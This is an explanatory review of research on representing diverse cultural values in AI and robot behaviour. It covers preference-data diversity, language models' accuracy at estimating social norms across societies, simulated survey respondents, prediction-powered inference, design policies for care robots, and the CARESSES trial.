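Even a broad sample reveals little about differences in values if participants choose between answers that all reflect the same ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region. Participants saw ordinary requests to a chatbot, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose the best of four answers in their own language. For the main analysis, the researchers had prepared answers that differed in values. Some were more traditional or religious and others more secular. Some put security first and others personal freedom.

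People within every country differed widely in their choices. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models gave secular answers that favoured self-expression, and these matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed.

This matters for training because developers usually have a model write the options that raters compare. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would not. If all four options are secular, religious raters still have to pick one, perhaps the warmest or the shortest. The data will then show which style they prefer but not that they wanted a religious answer, however many religious raters the developers recruited. When models wrote four answers independently,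 the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average.

The PRISM dataset has this problem despite its varied participants and 21 models. Zhang and colleagues tried four common training methods on it, and all four struggled to teach a model any of the values. Raising the randomness of the models' word choice didn't reliably produce more varied values. Instructing a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" worked better, and raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. All four training methods improved when they used answers produced this way, and one model with the instruction was more useful than 21 models without it. The researchers then used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries.

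The 60% also means that four sets in ten still had no traditional answer. Even when a model is prompted for variety, the range of answers depends on the model, and it may never include an option that is obvious to people in a particular village or care home.

The experiment used chatbots, but models also write options for robots, as they did for RobotEQ. For the bathroom door, a model might propose one knock, two knocks, or a knock followed by a polite announcement. A perfectly representative sample of a million people could rank these three options without revealing that some of them want the robot to enter without knocking and others want it to stay outside.

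## Can a language model stand in for the people who were not asked?

Language models already write many of the options that raters choose between, so developers may be tempted to have them also answer for people who are hard to reach. A model can produce a thousand simulated answers for people in rural Rwanda in minutes, without translators, travel or recruitment. Some researchers already use models in place of pilot participants. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), a study on disaster preparedness, used seven methods based on language models to predict how 189 real respondents would answer 16 questions, given only their demographic profiles. The predictions were meant to help test a questionnaire before it was sent out, and were not included in the final data.

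A robot can also rely on a model's picture of local norms without anyone planning it. If a company never asked anyone in Rwanda about bathroom doors, the vision-language model in its robot will still choose an action at one there, based on its training data.

### Estimating norms in the United States

Language models are very good at estimating average American opinion about everyday conduct. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings of 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans had rated a random 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any single participant's ratings. Among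 models released later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of participants and GPT-5 came closer than 97.8%.

This comparison favours the models, because they estimated an average while the participants gave their own ratings. A participant who knew exactly what other Americans think, but disagreed with them, would count as inaccurate. Each average came from about 40 ratings and typically had a standard error of 0.32, so individual ratings must have had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40).

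Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this advantage by asking 320 people to estimate the norms too. The six models they tested clearly beat the average person. Averaging people's estimates largely cancelled out their mistakes, which varied from person to person. Averaging the models' estimates helped little because the models made similar mistakes. Combining estimates from people and models worked best.

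High average accuracy can also hide large errors on individual behaviours. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, while participants rated it at 7.7. It rated reading in church at 2.7, compared with 6.4 among participants, and kissing at the movies at 7.4, compared with 4.6.

### Estimating differences between 90 societies

A company that sells robots abroad needs to know how norms there differ from those at home. To test whether language models can estimate these differences, Eriksson and colleagues compared four models' estimates with the 90-society survey from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. They asked each model to estimate the average rating of each of the 150 scenarios in each society, and repeated every question five times.

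A model can misjudge the size of the differences between societies or their pattern. Suppose the surveyed averages for some behaviour in three countries are −1, 0 and 1. Estimates of −0.4, 0 and 0.4 put the countries in the right order but shrink the differences to 40% of their real size, while estimates of 1, 0 and −1 keep the size but reverse the order. The researchers measured size by dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages, and measured the pattern with a correlation. They calculated both for each scenario and then averaged the results.

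| Model | Size of differences, compared with the survey | Correlation with the surveyed pattern | Average error, in points | Respondents less accurate than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.87 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.93 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.68 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.85 | 58% |

All four models made societies look more alike than they are. The correlations are also low, between 0.23 and 0.33. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation in that range correctly identifies the stricter of two societies about 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

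Chance errors in the survey explain little of the low correlations, since correcting for these errors raised them only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The student-heavy samples are a more serious concern. On freedom of choice, however, the survey's national averages had a correlation of 0.73 with representative surveys. If its averages reflect true national norms equally well, a model that predicted those norms perfectly would still score about 0.73. Asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

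The results in the last column of the table are much weaker than the American ones. The column also does not show how widely accuracy varied between societies. GPT-5 was more accurate than 94% of respondents in one society but only 5% in another. Errors were smaller in more developed societies, but these also tended to have less unusual norms and clearer contrasts between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Once the researchers accounted for both factors, most of the link with development disappeared, and for some models all of it did.

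Within a society, the models usually ranked the 150 scenarios well, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. This is easier because people nearly everywhere put the scenarios in a similar order. The models exaggerated the contrasts between scenarios, so their estimates were not simply too cautious. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked information about particular societies or the prompts failed to bring it out.

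#### Kissing and talking

The models were much better at estimating how societies differ on some behaviours than on others. For GPT-5, the correlation with the surveyed pattern averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was similar for the other models. Accuracy was generally higher for behaviours that people consider vulgar, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in these. This explanation is tentative because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

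A home robot will talk far more often than it will flirt, so the weak results on ordinary behaviour matter more to a manufacturer than the better results on kissing.

#### Other languages and other times

Prompting the models in local languages helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models restored between 22% and 69% of the missing variation. But some of the added variation did not match the survey. When the researchers asked the models about four societies in each of those societies' four languages, the extra differences matched the survey better for two of the models but not for the other two. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the surveyed difference between them in either English or Arabic.

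The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed over twenty years. Always predicting that a behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right for 56% of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65%, but the other three models were right for 46% to 52%.

#### When nobody names a country

Instructions to a robot, such as "tidy the hallway", rarely mention a country. Eriksson and colleagues therefore had the models rate all 150 scenarios with no country specified, and compared these default answers with each model's estimates for the 90 societies. For three models, the default answers were closest to their estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, the United States came second, just behind Australia.

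The default answers resemble the model's own estimate of American norms, but that estimate can be wrong, so Americans don't necessarily get a robot that follows American norms. When the researchers compared the default answers with the survey's actual results, the United States was only the 4th to 24th closest society, depending on the model.

Developers can easily add the country to the prompt, but this changes a model's estimates only slightly. A model's estimates for a named society differed from its average across all societies by about 0.2 points, while its typical error was between 0.7 and 0.9 points.

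Accuracy ratings can also make generic answers look better than they are. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025), people from China, India, Iran and the United States rated rules of conduct that other people or GPT-4 had drawn from the plots of films made in the raters' own countries. They found GPT-4's rules about as accurate as the human ones, but less specific to their culture. A rule such as "It is good to help your family" would be accurate in all four countries, but it wouldn't help a robot learn how their norms differ.

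### Household scenes from 64 countries

Language models can also stand in for people when researchers build a test for robots. Han and colleagues began each scene in the RobotValues benchmark with a real World Values Survey respondent from one of 64 countries. One was a 53-year-old married woman in a Libyan city who worked part-time and lived with a parent-in-law. They used details about her household, health and work, but none of her answers about values.

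Language models then generated a household problem, possible actions for the robot, and a first-person reaction to each action for each person affected. A model used these reactions to identify which value each action served. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's point of view. After automatic filtering, one of the researchers spent about 30 hours removing faulty pictures, which left 8,707 scenes with 59,612 actions.

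Two of the researchers also checked about 100 cases at each stage to see whether the automatic filters were reliable, and their judgements largely matched the filters' results. For the values, they checked whether the label fitted the action and the invented reactions, so a reaction could pass even if nobody in Libya would have it.

The 64 countries show that the researchers tried to vary the scenes. RobotValues also covers ten kinds of room, five times of day and many types of household, so a model can't do well just by handling one kind of kitchen. But the reactions show how language models imagine people with those profiles, rather than how people in the 64 countries would react, so a company could not use them to find out what Libyans want from a robot. The results from the 90 societies also suggest that models imagine such people as too similar.

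The benchmark's main purpose is to see what robots' models choose when values conflict, which doesn't require representative reactions. In the first test, the models choose which action is most appropriate, and no choice counts as the right answer.

#### Safety before privacy

Han and colleagues gave this test to ten vision-language models used in robotics. The models were generally more likely to choose actions that served safety or accommodated people's routines than actions that protected privacy or sensitive information. The researchers consider this worrying because privacy is a well-known concern about household robots.

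No people took the same test, so it is unclear whether the models give privacy less weight than any particular group does. To find out, researchers would need to have people from the target population choose between the same actions. In the burst-pipe survey, the average American also put safety first. The models were also fairly small, most with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers left out a larger Google model because testing it would have been too expensive and slow.

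#### Telling a robot to put privacy first

An owner who dislikes a robot's default could tell it what to prioritise. Han and colleagues tested this by naming a value and checking whether the model chose an action that served it. The model succeeded 65% to 80% of the time when its default choice already served that value, but only 13% to 25% of the time when the instruction conflicted with its default.

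In these conflicting cases, six of the ten models did worse than random choice, which would have succeeded about 20% of the time. But a model that ignored the instruction completely would mostly have repeated its default and scored close to zero, so the instructions had some effect, though too little to rely on. Misunderstanding the actions does not explain many of the failures, because even when a model correctly identified which value an action served, it followed the conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time.

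Fine-tuning on part of the benchmark helped a great deal. One model with 2 billion parameters improved from 18% to 78% on conflicting cases in scenes it had not seen. It also improved from 48% to 54% on a different test of choosing text answers that reflected a requested value.

Training can make a small model much better at following this kind of instruction, but the model learns what each value means from the language models' labels. If those labels count knocking and then entering as respect for privacy, the tuned robot will knock and enter when an owner asks for privacy, even if the owner wanted it to stay outside.

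### How many people is a model worth?

Simulated participants can be wrong about individuals as well as about averages. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such simulations, describes an experiment that compared models' answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities. The experiment tested whether a model told to answer as a member of a group sounds like people in that group or like outsiders describing them. For example, a model asked to answer as a blind person could write what sighted people imagine a blind person would want. The researchers who ran the experiment warn that models can misrepresent groups and make their members seem too similar. Yao and colleagues likewise found that simulations understated the diversity of the four Asian communities in their study.

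*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses how accurately a model estimates population averages as a number of respondents. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. If 60% of a population approves of something, a random sample of 24 people will typically be off by 10 percentage points, so a model that is typically off by 10 points on such questions is worth 24 people.

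Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models on 961 questions from seven older survey programmes. A model's answers were as informative as asking between 6 and 23 people, with Claude-Fable-5.2 doing best. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49 people, but these polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe. On the three survey programmes, such as Afrobarometer, that cover populations with less presence online, the best model was equivalent to only 13 to 17 people.

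For the average public opinion question, even the best model tested provided about as much information as a random sample the size of a small pilot. Relying on that model for any single question would be risky, because the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its squared error. Answers to questions about robots may also be harder to predict than those about public opinion, since people have written less about robots.

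Asking more models helps little. Sixteen models combined gave as much information as asking 25 people. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, as it is with a handful of similar raters.

Giving the model real answers helped much more. For 20 groups in an American poll, such as women, younger voters and party members, using Claude-Fable-5.2 alone was as informative as asking 27 members of the group. When the researchers gave it the poll's real overall result for the same question, that number rose to 163. A model can apparently estimate how far a familiar group differs from the average better than it can estimate the average itself.

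A company can combine a model with n randomly sampled people by treating the model as r more:

combined estimate = (n × people's result + r × model's prediction) ÷ (n + r)

Suppose approval is 60% among 24 randomly sampled people, and a model whose prediction is given the weight of 15 people predicts 80%. The combined estimate is (24 × 60% + 15 × 80%) ÷ 39, or about 68%, and it should be about as accurate as a sample of 39 people. But the model's weight is based on its record on other questions. If the model is much less accurate on this one, the company will have moved its estimate 8 points in the wrong direction. Bang and colleagues recommend keeping full human samples for groups with little presence online and for single questions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

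### Correcting predictions with a human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* uses real answers to correct the model, so it doesn't depend on the model's past record. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid confidence intervals whatever model supplies the predictions. A company first needs a large file of people's characteristics, such as a census sample. The model predicts an answer for everyone in the file. The company then asks a smaller random sample from the same population and compares their real answers with the model's predictions for them:

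estimate = average prediction in the file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample

Suppose the predictions for a million people average 70% approval. For the 400 people in the sample, the predictions average 68%, but only 57% approve. The model overestimated their approval by 11 points, so the estimate for the million is 70 − 11 = 59%. This is slightly above the sample's 57% because, by chance, the sample contained too few people with high predicted approval.

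If the model had been 10 points higher for everyone, the two averages would have been 80% and 78%, the correction would have grown to 21 points, and the estimate would still have been 59%. A constant bias cancels out completely, and other biases cancel out on average over many samples.

The benefit is greater precision. The sample only has to measure the part of people's answers that the model fails to predict. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variation between individuals and the file is very large,

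effective sample size ≈ n ÷ (1 − R²)

With an R² of 0.1, the 400 people count as about 444. This reduces the margin of error only from 4.9 points to 4.6.

In practice, the gains from language models have been even smaller. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, with a file of more than three million people. For estimates of averages, statistical models trained on earlier survey answers increased the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%. Language models increased it by less than 3%, equivalent to adding fewer than 12 people to a sample of 400.

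Language models may still be useful for new questions, because trained predictors need earlier answers to learn from. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini was about as accurate as a predictor trained on 1,000 real answers, and no set of answers that large exists for questions about robots at bathroom doors.

Bad predictions can make the estimate less precise. If a model's answers were no better than coin flips, the differences between real answers and predictions would have about twice the variance of the real answers alone, and the 400 people would count as only about 200. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by relying less on the predictions when they are poor.

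#### What the human sample must satisfy

The correction is only as good as the sample used to calculate it. In the earlier example of a poster, 70% of the volunteers approved of the robot but only 58% of the town did. Suppose a model predicts a 65% chance of approval for every resident. That is 5 points too low for the volunteers, so the method adds 5 points to its estimate for the town. The result is 70%, the same as the volunteers' answer, and simulating a million residents would not change it. Wei and Zhu point out that the method doesn't correct bias from people who are missing or refuse to answer.

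The sample and the file must therefore represent the same target population, if necessary after reweighting. They must also record characteristics the same way. If the census lists a carer as employed and the survey lists the same person as unemployed, the model will make different predictions for the same kind of person, and its errors won't cancel. Researchers also must not correct the model using answers it has learned from, or its errors will look smaller than they are.

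Finally, the sample has to be large enough overall and within each group whose views the company wants to know separately. A model's estimates may be too high for hearing people and too low for deaf people, so a correction based mostly on hearing people could make the estimate for deaf people worse. Correcting that estimate requires answers from deaf people, and a handful would give a very unstable correction. Language models gave at best a 3% gain in Wei and Zhu's averages. With that gain, a margin of error of 10 points would take about 90 deaf participants instead of 92.

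## How should a robot behave where norms differ?

A company could survey enough people in every group, including deaf people, find that they disagree, and still have to decide how to program the robot. Suppose an 84-year-old woman in a care home skips her evening blood-pressure tablet. The nurses know, and the doctor considers a single missed dose harmless. Her care robot is about to set up her nightly video call with her daughter, and could tell the daughter about the missed dose. Some people would see that as a breach of the woman's privacy, while others would think it wrong to withhold information about her health from her daughter.

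### Five policies for one missed tablet

Engineers have five main ways to handle such a case, and they can combine them.

| Policy | What the robot does about the tablet | Whose judgement decides |
|---|---|---|
| One rule everywhere | Never tells relatives without permission | The manufacturer's |
| Defaults by country | Tells the daughter in one country, keeps quiet in another | The majority's in each country |
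| Rules set by the institution or community | Follows the care home's policy on relatives | That of managers, or of residents, relatives and staff together |
| Learning from the user | Does what the woman's earlier reactions suggest | The user's |
| Asking, or taking the most cautious action | Asks her before the call, or avoids the worse mistake | The user's, or that of whoever ranked the mistakes |

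#### One rule everywhere

A single rule is the easiest policy to test, and everyone who meets the robot can learn what to expect. To choose the rule fairly, the manufacturer would need judgements from a sample of everyone who will live with the robot. A single rule works best where people already agree. *Equanimity in HRI* (2026), which applies ideas about unobtrusive technology to robots, gives the example of a robot that lets passengers out of a lift before it enters.

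People agree much less about families and medicine. If 70% of residents in some country want their children to know about missed tablets, a worldwide ban on telling relatives goes against the wishes of most residents there, and they cannot change the robot's behaviour. Sermanet and colleagues, who built the ASIMOV benchmark, reject a universal constitution for robots.

#### Defaults by country

In this approach, the company surveys each country and programs the robot to do what the majority there prefers. This requires a representative sample from every country, because language models estimate national differences too poorly to replace surveys. Even with perfect data, a default that 60% of people support is wrong for the other 40%.

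The company also has to decide which country a person belongs to. *Diversity-aware social robots meet people* (Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2022) begins with Mayra, a Sri Lankan woman in Genoa whose small robot knows about Sri Lanka and helps her learn Italian. A default based on location would treat Mayra as Italian, and one based on nationality would treat her as if she had never left Sri Lanka.

#### Rules set by the institution or community

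A care home can write its own policy on what the robot may tell relatives. *Equanimity in HRI* recommends co-design, in which future users help with the design and different groups get different local solutions. A home with 40 residents doesn't need a sample, because somebody can ask all 40. But the people who write the policy may have interests of their own. Managers might prefer to tell relatives everything because it prevents complaints, and residents too ill to attend meetings about it will have no say.

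The home also needs a robot it can adjust. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes navigation software with settings for how closely the robot passes people, which side it yields to and how much it defers to groups. A separate layer handles collision avoidance, so the home could change these settings without retraining the robot or giving up that protection.

Rules stated in words are less dependable, because models often don't follow an instruction to put a particular value first. Even a model that seems to obey may just be doing what is customary. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, tests for this by taking cases in which a model followed a household rule, reversing the rule and running the cases again. It includes 11 episodes in both versions. By the same method, a robot that keeps quiet about the tablet when told "don't tell relatives" should mention it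 when told "tell relatives".

*ACME* (2026), a dataset on how robots move among people in different cultures, points out that many local rules are unwritten. A robot would have to learn them by watching people. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this in simulated cafés, shops and other places. Everyone there follows an arbitrary hidden rule, such as queuing in a zigzag, and a red cross appears beside anyone who breaks it. The model has 200 steps to work out the rule. It then has to run errands where the shortest route would break the rule, sometimes in a new building.

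The best model completed its errands without a violation in 55.3% of the tests. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after their own violations but learned little from other people's. In a care home, such a robot would have to offend residents itself before it learned what offends them. Disapproval is also harder to read in real life than a red cross in a test, although real norms usually have reasons that make them easier to guess. Some of the test's rules reserve doors or seats for certain social groups, so a robot that learns local rules well could also learn unjust ones, and it would still be unsettled whether the robot should follow them.

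*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) tests learning through conversation, with 1,264 scenarios based on norms from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. A model repeatedly meets a simulated character and tries to get something from them, which the character grants only if the model shows the right manners. Another model judges the conversations. A good score would therefore show that a model can adapt to a simulated Japanese person, who might not behave as real Japanese people do.

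#### Learning from the user

The robot could instead notice that the woman was annoyed when it told her daughter about a missed appointment, and keep quiet about the skipped tablet. This policy needs no survey, but it gives the robot very little data, because she may skip a tablet only twice a year. Her reaction also comes after the daughter has heard the news.

People also differ over whether they want a robot to learn about them. For *Cultural Design of Domestic Robots* (2012), Lee, Sung and colleagues asked 20 people in South Korea and 20 in the United States to design their ideal home robot. Five of the Americans wanted it to learn their habits, routines and preferences. Eight of the Koreans wanted it only to answer questions or report on its work, not to start conversations. Several Koreans but only two Americans included buttons or remote controls. The samples were small, and the Americans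 made collages from magazines while the Koreans drew, so the materials may explain some of the difference.

#### Asking, or taking the most cautious action

The robot could also ask the woman before the call. Whether a question is worth the bother depends on how sure the robot is and how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that she wants her daughter to know. Suppose that telling the daughter against her wishes does 10 units of harm, keeping quiet against her wishes does 4, and a question does 1. The expected harm is then

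telling: 10 × (1 − p)

keeping quiet: 4 × p

asking: 1

Telling is best if p is above 90%, and keeping quiet is best if p is below 25%. In between, the robot should ask.

If she has fallen asleep and the daughter is already on the line, the robot can choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. It would keep quiet, which risks 4 units of harm instead of 10. If she had missed a drug that prevents seizures, keeping quiet might risk 100, and the cautious action would be to tell somebody. A robot can therefore follow the instruction "be cautious" only after someone has judged how bad each mistake is. That judgement also depends on the person, since a question would do more harm to the Koreans who did not want their robot to start conversations.

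### How CARESSES represented culture

In CARESSES, a project funded by the European Union and Japan, a robot for older people combined national defaults with learning and asking questions. *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* (Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues, 2019) explains how the robot stored cultural knowledge.

The first of its three layers lists concepts from many cultures, such as foods, greetings, holidays and the distance at which to stand from someone. The second gives each concept a "likeliness" for each national culture. For example, the likeliness that a British person does some sport is 0.7. Precise statistics are rare, so the researchers mostly used five levels, from 0.05 for "very low" to 0.7 for "very high". The third layer stores information about the robot's user. If Dorothy Smith, an invented British user, says that she does no sport, the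 robot records a 0 for her and stops using the national figure.

The robot fills in the third layer by asking questions, starting with whatever is most likely for the user's culture. It would ask Mrs Smith about tea at breakfast long before it asked about miso soup. If it has no information on whether she eats breakfast, it asks that first.

A Bayesian network also lets the robot use a person's answer about one habit to update its expectations about their other habits. Ham and cheese are both common at breakfast in Germany and uncommon in Italy. When an Italian user says that she eats ham, the network raises the probability that her habits are partly German, which also raises the probability that she eats cheese.

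#### A test with breakfast and holidays

Bruno and colleagues tested the method without a robot by asking 124 Italians and 35 Germans to answer 122 questions online about food, sport, holidays and dealing with other people. They then simulated the order in which a robot would have asked the questions, and counted how many it needed to find the things that were true of each person. In one comparison, a version with the network found half of those things with less than half as many questions as a random order needed.

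The network did better than a random order even when the researchers started it with the assumption that an Italian or German was probably Japanese. In more than 85% of tests, it eventually settled on the person's declared nationality. For Germans living in Italy, starting from Italian habits generally worked better than starting from German ones.

The test shows that a robot with national information can ask fewer questions about breakfast and holidays. It provides little evidence about the missed tablet, where the harm from a wrong guess matters more than the number of questions. The national figures also came from the researchers' own analysis of online documents about typical Italians, Germans and Japanese, so the people who wrote those documents had some influence on the robot's initial assumptions about its user.

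### Are national defaults stereotypes?

The main objection to national defaults is that they treat people as examples of their nationality. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge this risk, warning that a robot with only national knowledge might assume that all British women have tea at five. They reply that a stereotype applies what is true of most people to everyone, while a likeliness of 0.7 allows for exceptions and can be revised once the robot knows more about the person. They add that a robot with no cultural knowledge would need a long and tedious set-up, or would have to work with reduced abilities until it had learned enough.

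A calculation shows how quickly a default can give way. Suppose that 80% of older people in the woman's country generally like to share health news with their children, and the other 20% generally don't. Those who like to share agree to pass on any particular piece of news 80% of the time, and the others agree 20% of the time. The robot asks her each time there is news. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of her answer if she likes to share ÷ chance of her answer if she doesn't)

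The odds that she likes to share start at 80 to 20, or 4. Each refusal multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or a quarter. The last column shows the result in a country where only 20% of older people like to share.

| Refusals so far | Chance that she likes to share | Chance that she wants the next item shared | Same chance in the 20% country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 68% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 24% |
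| 2 | 20% | 32% | 21% |
| 3 | 6% | 24% | 20% |

The two national defaults initially differ by 36 percentage points on the chance that she wants the next item shared. After three refusals they differ by about 3 points, so the estimate depends mostly on her own answers rather than her nationality. With the harms from the earlier example, the robot asks her three times and then keeps quiet. In the other country it would stop asking after one refusal, so she is asked two extra questions because her preferences are unusual for her country.

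The reply works only if the designers leave room for doubt. If they had assumed that 99% of people like to share, the robot would still put the chance that she does at 61% after three refusals. If they had assumed 100%, no number of refusals would change its estimate. Bruno and colleagues give the example of an Italian woman from a German-speaking province, for whom the network might start at 70% Italian, 30% German and 0% Japanese. If that woman had married into a Japanese family, her answers could never raise the Japanese figure above zero. The calculation also treats each refusal as independent evidence. If all three refusals came in the week after a quarrel with her daughter, they are weaker evidence than the table suggests.

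The order of the questions is also a problem, because a robot that asks first about what is typical of a culture learns last how its user differs from it. If she gets tired after twenty questions, the robot may have learned that she drinks tea and celebrates Christmas, but not that she wants her family kept out of her medical affairs.

Finally, a robot acts on its first guess before it has any evidence. In one of the project's scripted scenes, a robot infers from Mrs Chakrabarti's sari that she is Indian and greets her with a namaste. It then annoys her by using her first name, and apologises. An apology can repair a mistake about a name, but it can't undo telling the daughter that her mother missed a tablet. A national default is therefore easier to defend for greetings and topics of conversation than for private information, where the robot should ask first.

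### What the CARESSES trial could show

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial that ended the project, which took place in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Staff nominated 134 residents. After screening, refusals and withdrawals, 33 residents with a mean age of 82 completed the trial. Of these, 15 identified with English culture, 15 with Indian and 3 with Japanese.

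Twelve residents received Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall, with the full cultural software. Eleven received a Pepper with a generic and more limited store of knowledge, and ten received their usual care. Those with robots had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, in which they could talk, play games, listen to music or call their families. Both versions adapted to the individual, but the generic one started with poorer guesses and might bow to an English resident or ask about sumo wrestling.

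The clearest result concerned emotional wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full cultural robot (12) | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| Generic robot (11) | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| Usual care (10) | 82.8 | 67.6 |

The cultural robot group differed significantly from the usual care group (p = 0.019), as did the two robot groups combined (p = 0.031). Much of the gap comes from the 15-point fall among residents without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention that some of these residents may have been disappointed to see others get one. The two tables of comparisons contain 24 tests, of which about one would be significant by chance. The two significant results concern the same outcome and share most of their participants, so they hardly count as separate findings.

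Middlesex University's *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* (2020) reported that residents with the cultural robot "saw a significant improvement in their mental health". Their scores rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. The significant difference was between these residents and those who had no robot.

Comparing the two robots tests whether cultural knowledge helps. After two weeks, residents rated the cultural competence of the cultural robot at 22.4 out of 28 and that of the generic robot at 21.3. The difference is smaller than its standard error of about 1.5, so it could easily be due to chance. On a measure of how much emotional problems limited daily activities, residents with the generic robot got worse and those with the cultural robot did not, but the difference between the groups was not quite significant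 (p = 0.066). For overall mental health, the paper's text reports p = 0.065 for the comparison between the robots, but a table gives the same figure for the comparison with usual care.

The trial was too small to settle the matter. With groups of 12 and 11, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. It would have detected a difference of half a standard deviation about one time in five. A trial with a good chance of detecting that would need about 64 people in each group. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were too small, and explain that they had only two robots and each test took two weeks.

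Even if the cultural robot had clearly done better, the result would have been ambiguous, because the generic one sometimes made strange guesses. A third robot that asked residents what they liked instead of guessing would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers also left out medicine reminders because of ethical concerns, so the trial provides no evidence on how a robot should handle the missed tablet.

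### Does culturally matched behaviour help?

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots, including several in which researchers matched a robot's behaviour to a culture.

One of the larger experiments involved 80 American and 80 Chinese pairs of students. Participants were more likely to follow a robot's advice if it came in their culture's usual style, which was direct for the Americans and indirect for the Chinese. The Chinese students were less inclined than the Americans to take the robot's advice in either style. A smaller experiment gave a robot receptionist Arabic or American manners and found no evidence that its 30 participants preferred the robot that resembled them.

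Research on distance shows how a plausible cultural setting can fail. Twelve Arab and twelve German participants placed robots where they thought the robots should stand for a conversation. The Arab participants put the robots closer to each other and to themselves. Lim and colleagues report that when robots then stood at the "Arab" and "German" distances, there was no strong evidence that either group preferred its own. An engineer who relied only on the first experiment would have programmed a cultural difference that users might not care about, although a real preference could also have gone undetected in groups of twelve.

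Language makes other results harder to interpret. Egyptians preferred a robot that spoke Arabic and greeted them in the Egyptian way, and Japanese participants preferred one that spoke Japanese and used a Japanese greeting. Dutch participants preferred a German robot to a Japanese one, but 46% of the reasons they gave concerned how well they could understand it. It is obviously useful for a robot to speak a language the user understands, but these preferences don't show that a matching bow or handshake would also be useful.

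Lim and colleagues conclude that cultural sensitivity seems to promote acceptance, but point out that people adapt to robots, as they do to foreigners. Cultural matching may be unnecessary when a robot helps with a physical task, but developers still use it for greetings. *S.E.A.G.R* (2026) describes a framework for a greeting robot that combines a cultural layer with one for emotions, and cites earlier evidence that culturally aligned greetings reduce discomfort.

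### When the user is not the only one affected

Learning what the user wants is not enough when other people's interests are also at stake. Bruno and colleagues mention that someone in a block of flats might want the robot to speak quietly in the evening to avoid disturbing the neighbours. Their system treats this as the user's preference, so if the user doesn't care about the neighbours, the robot will learn to be loud.

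The CARESSES trial avoided most such conflicts because every participant had a single bedroom and used the robot in private. In a shared room, a spoken question about a woman's medication would reveal it to her roommate. The robot could show the question on a screen instead, but if she can't see well, it has to choose between her convenience and her privacy. The roommate may also not want a talking robot in the room.

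Guests are in a similar position. Four of the Americans who designed robots for Lee and colleagues wanted theirs to interact with everyone in the home, including visitors. But a visitor might not want to talk to a robot, or might not want it to remember the conversation.

A robot has almost no chance to learn about passers-by. Zeng and colleagues call people who happen to share a space with a robot "incidentally copresent persons". They point out that a cleaning or delivery robot may meet more of these people than users, and that their reactions range from curiosity to vandalism, yet most research concerns users. A passer-by in a corridor is gone in a few seconds, so the robot has to rely on a general rule or a local default. If its owner has taught it to hurry, the passer-by bears the consequences of the owner's preference.

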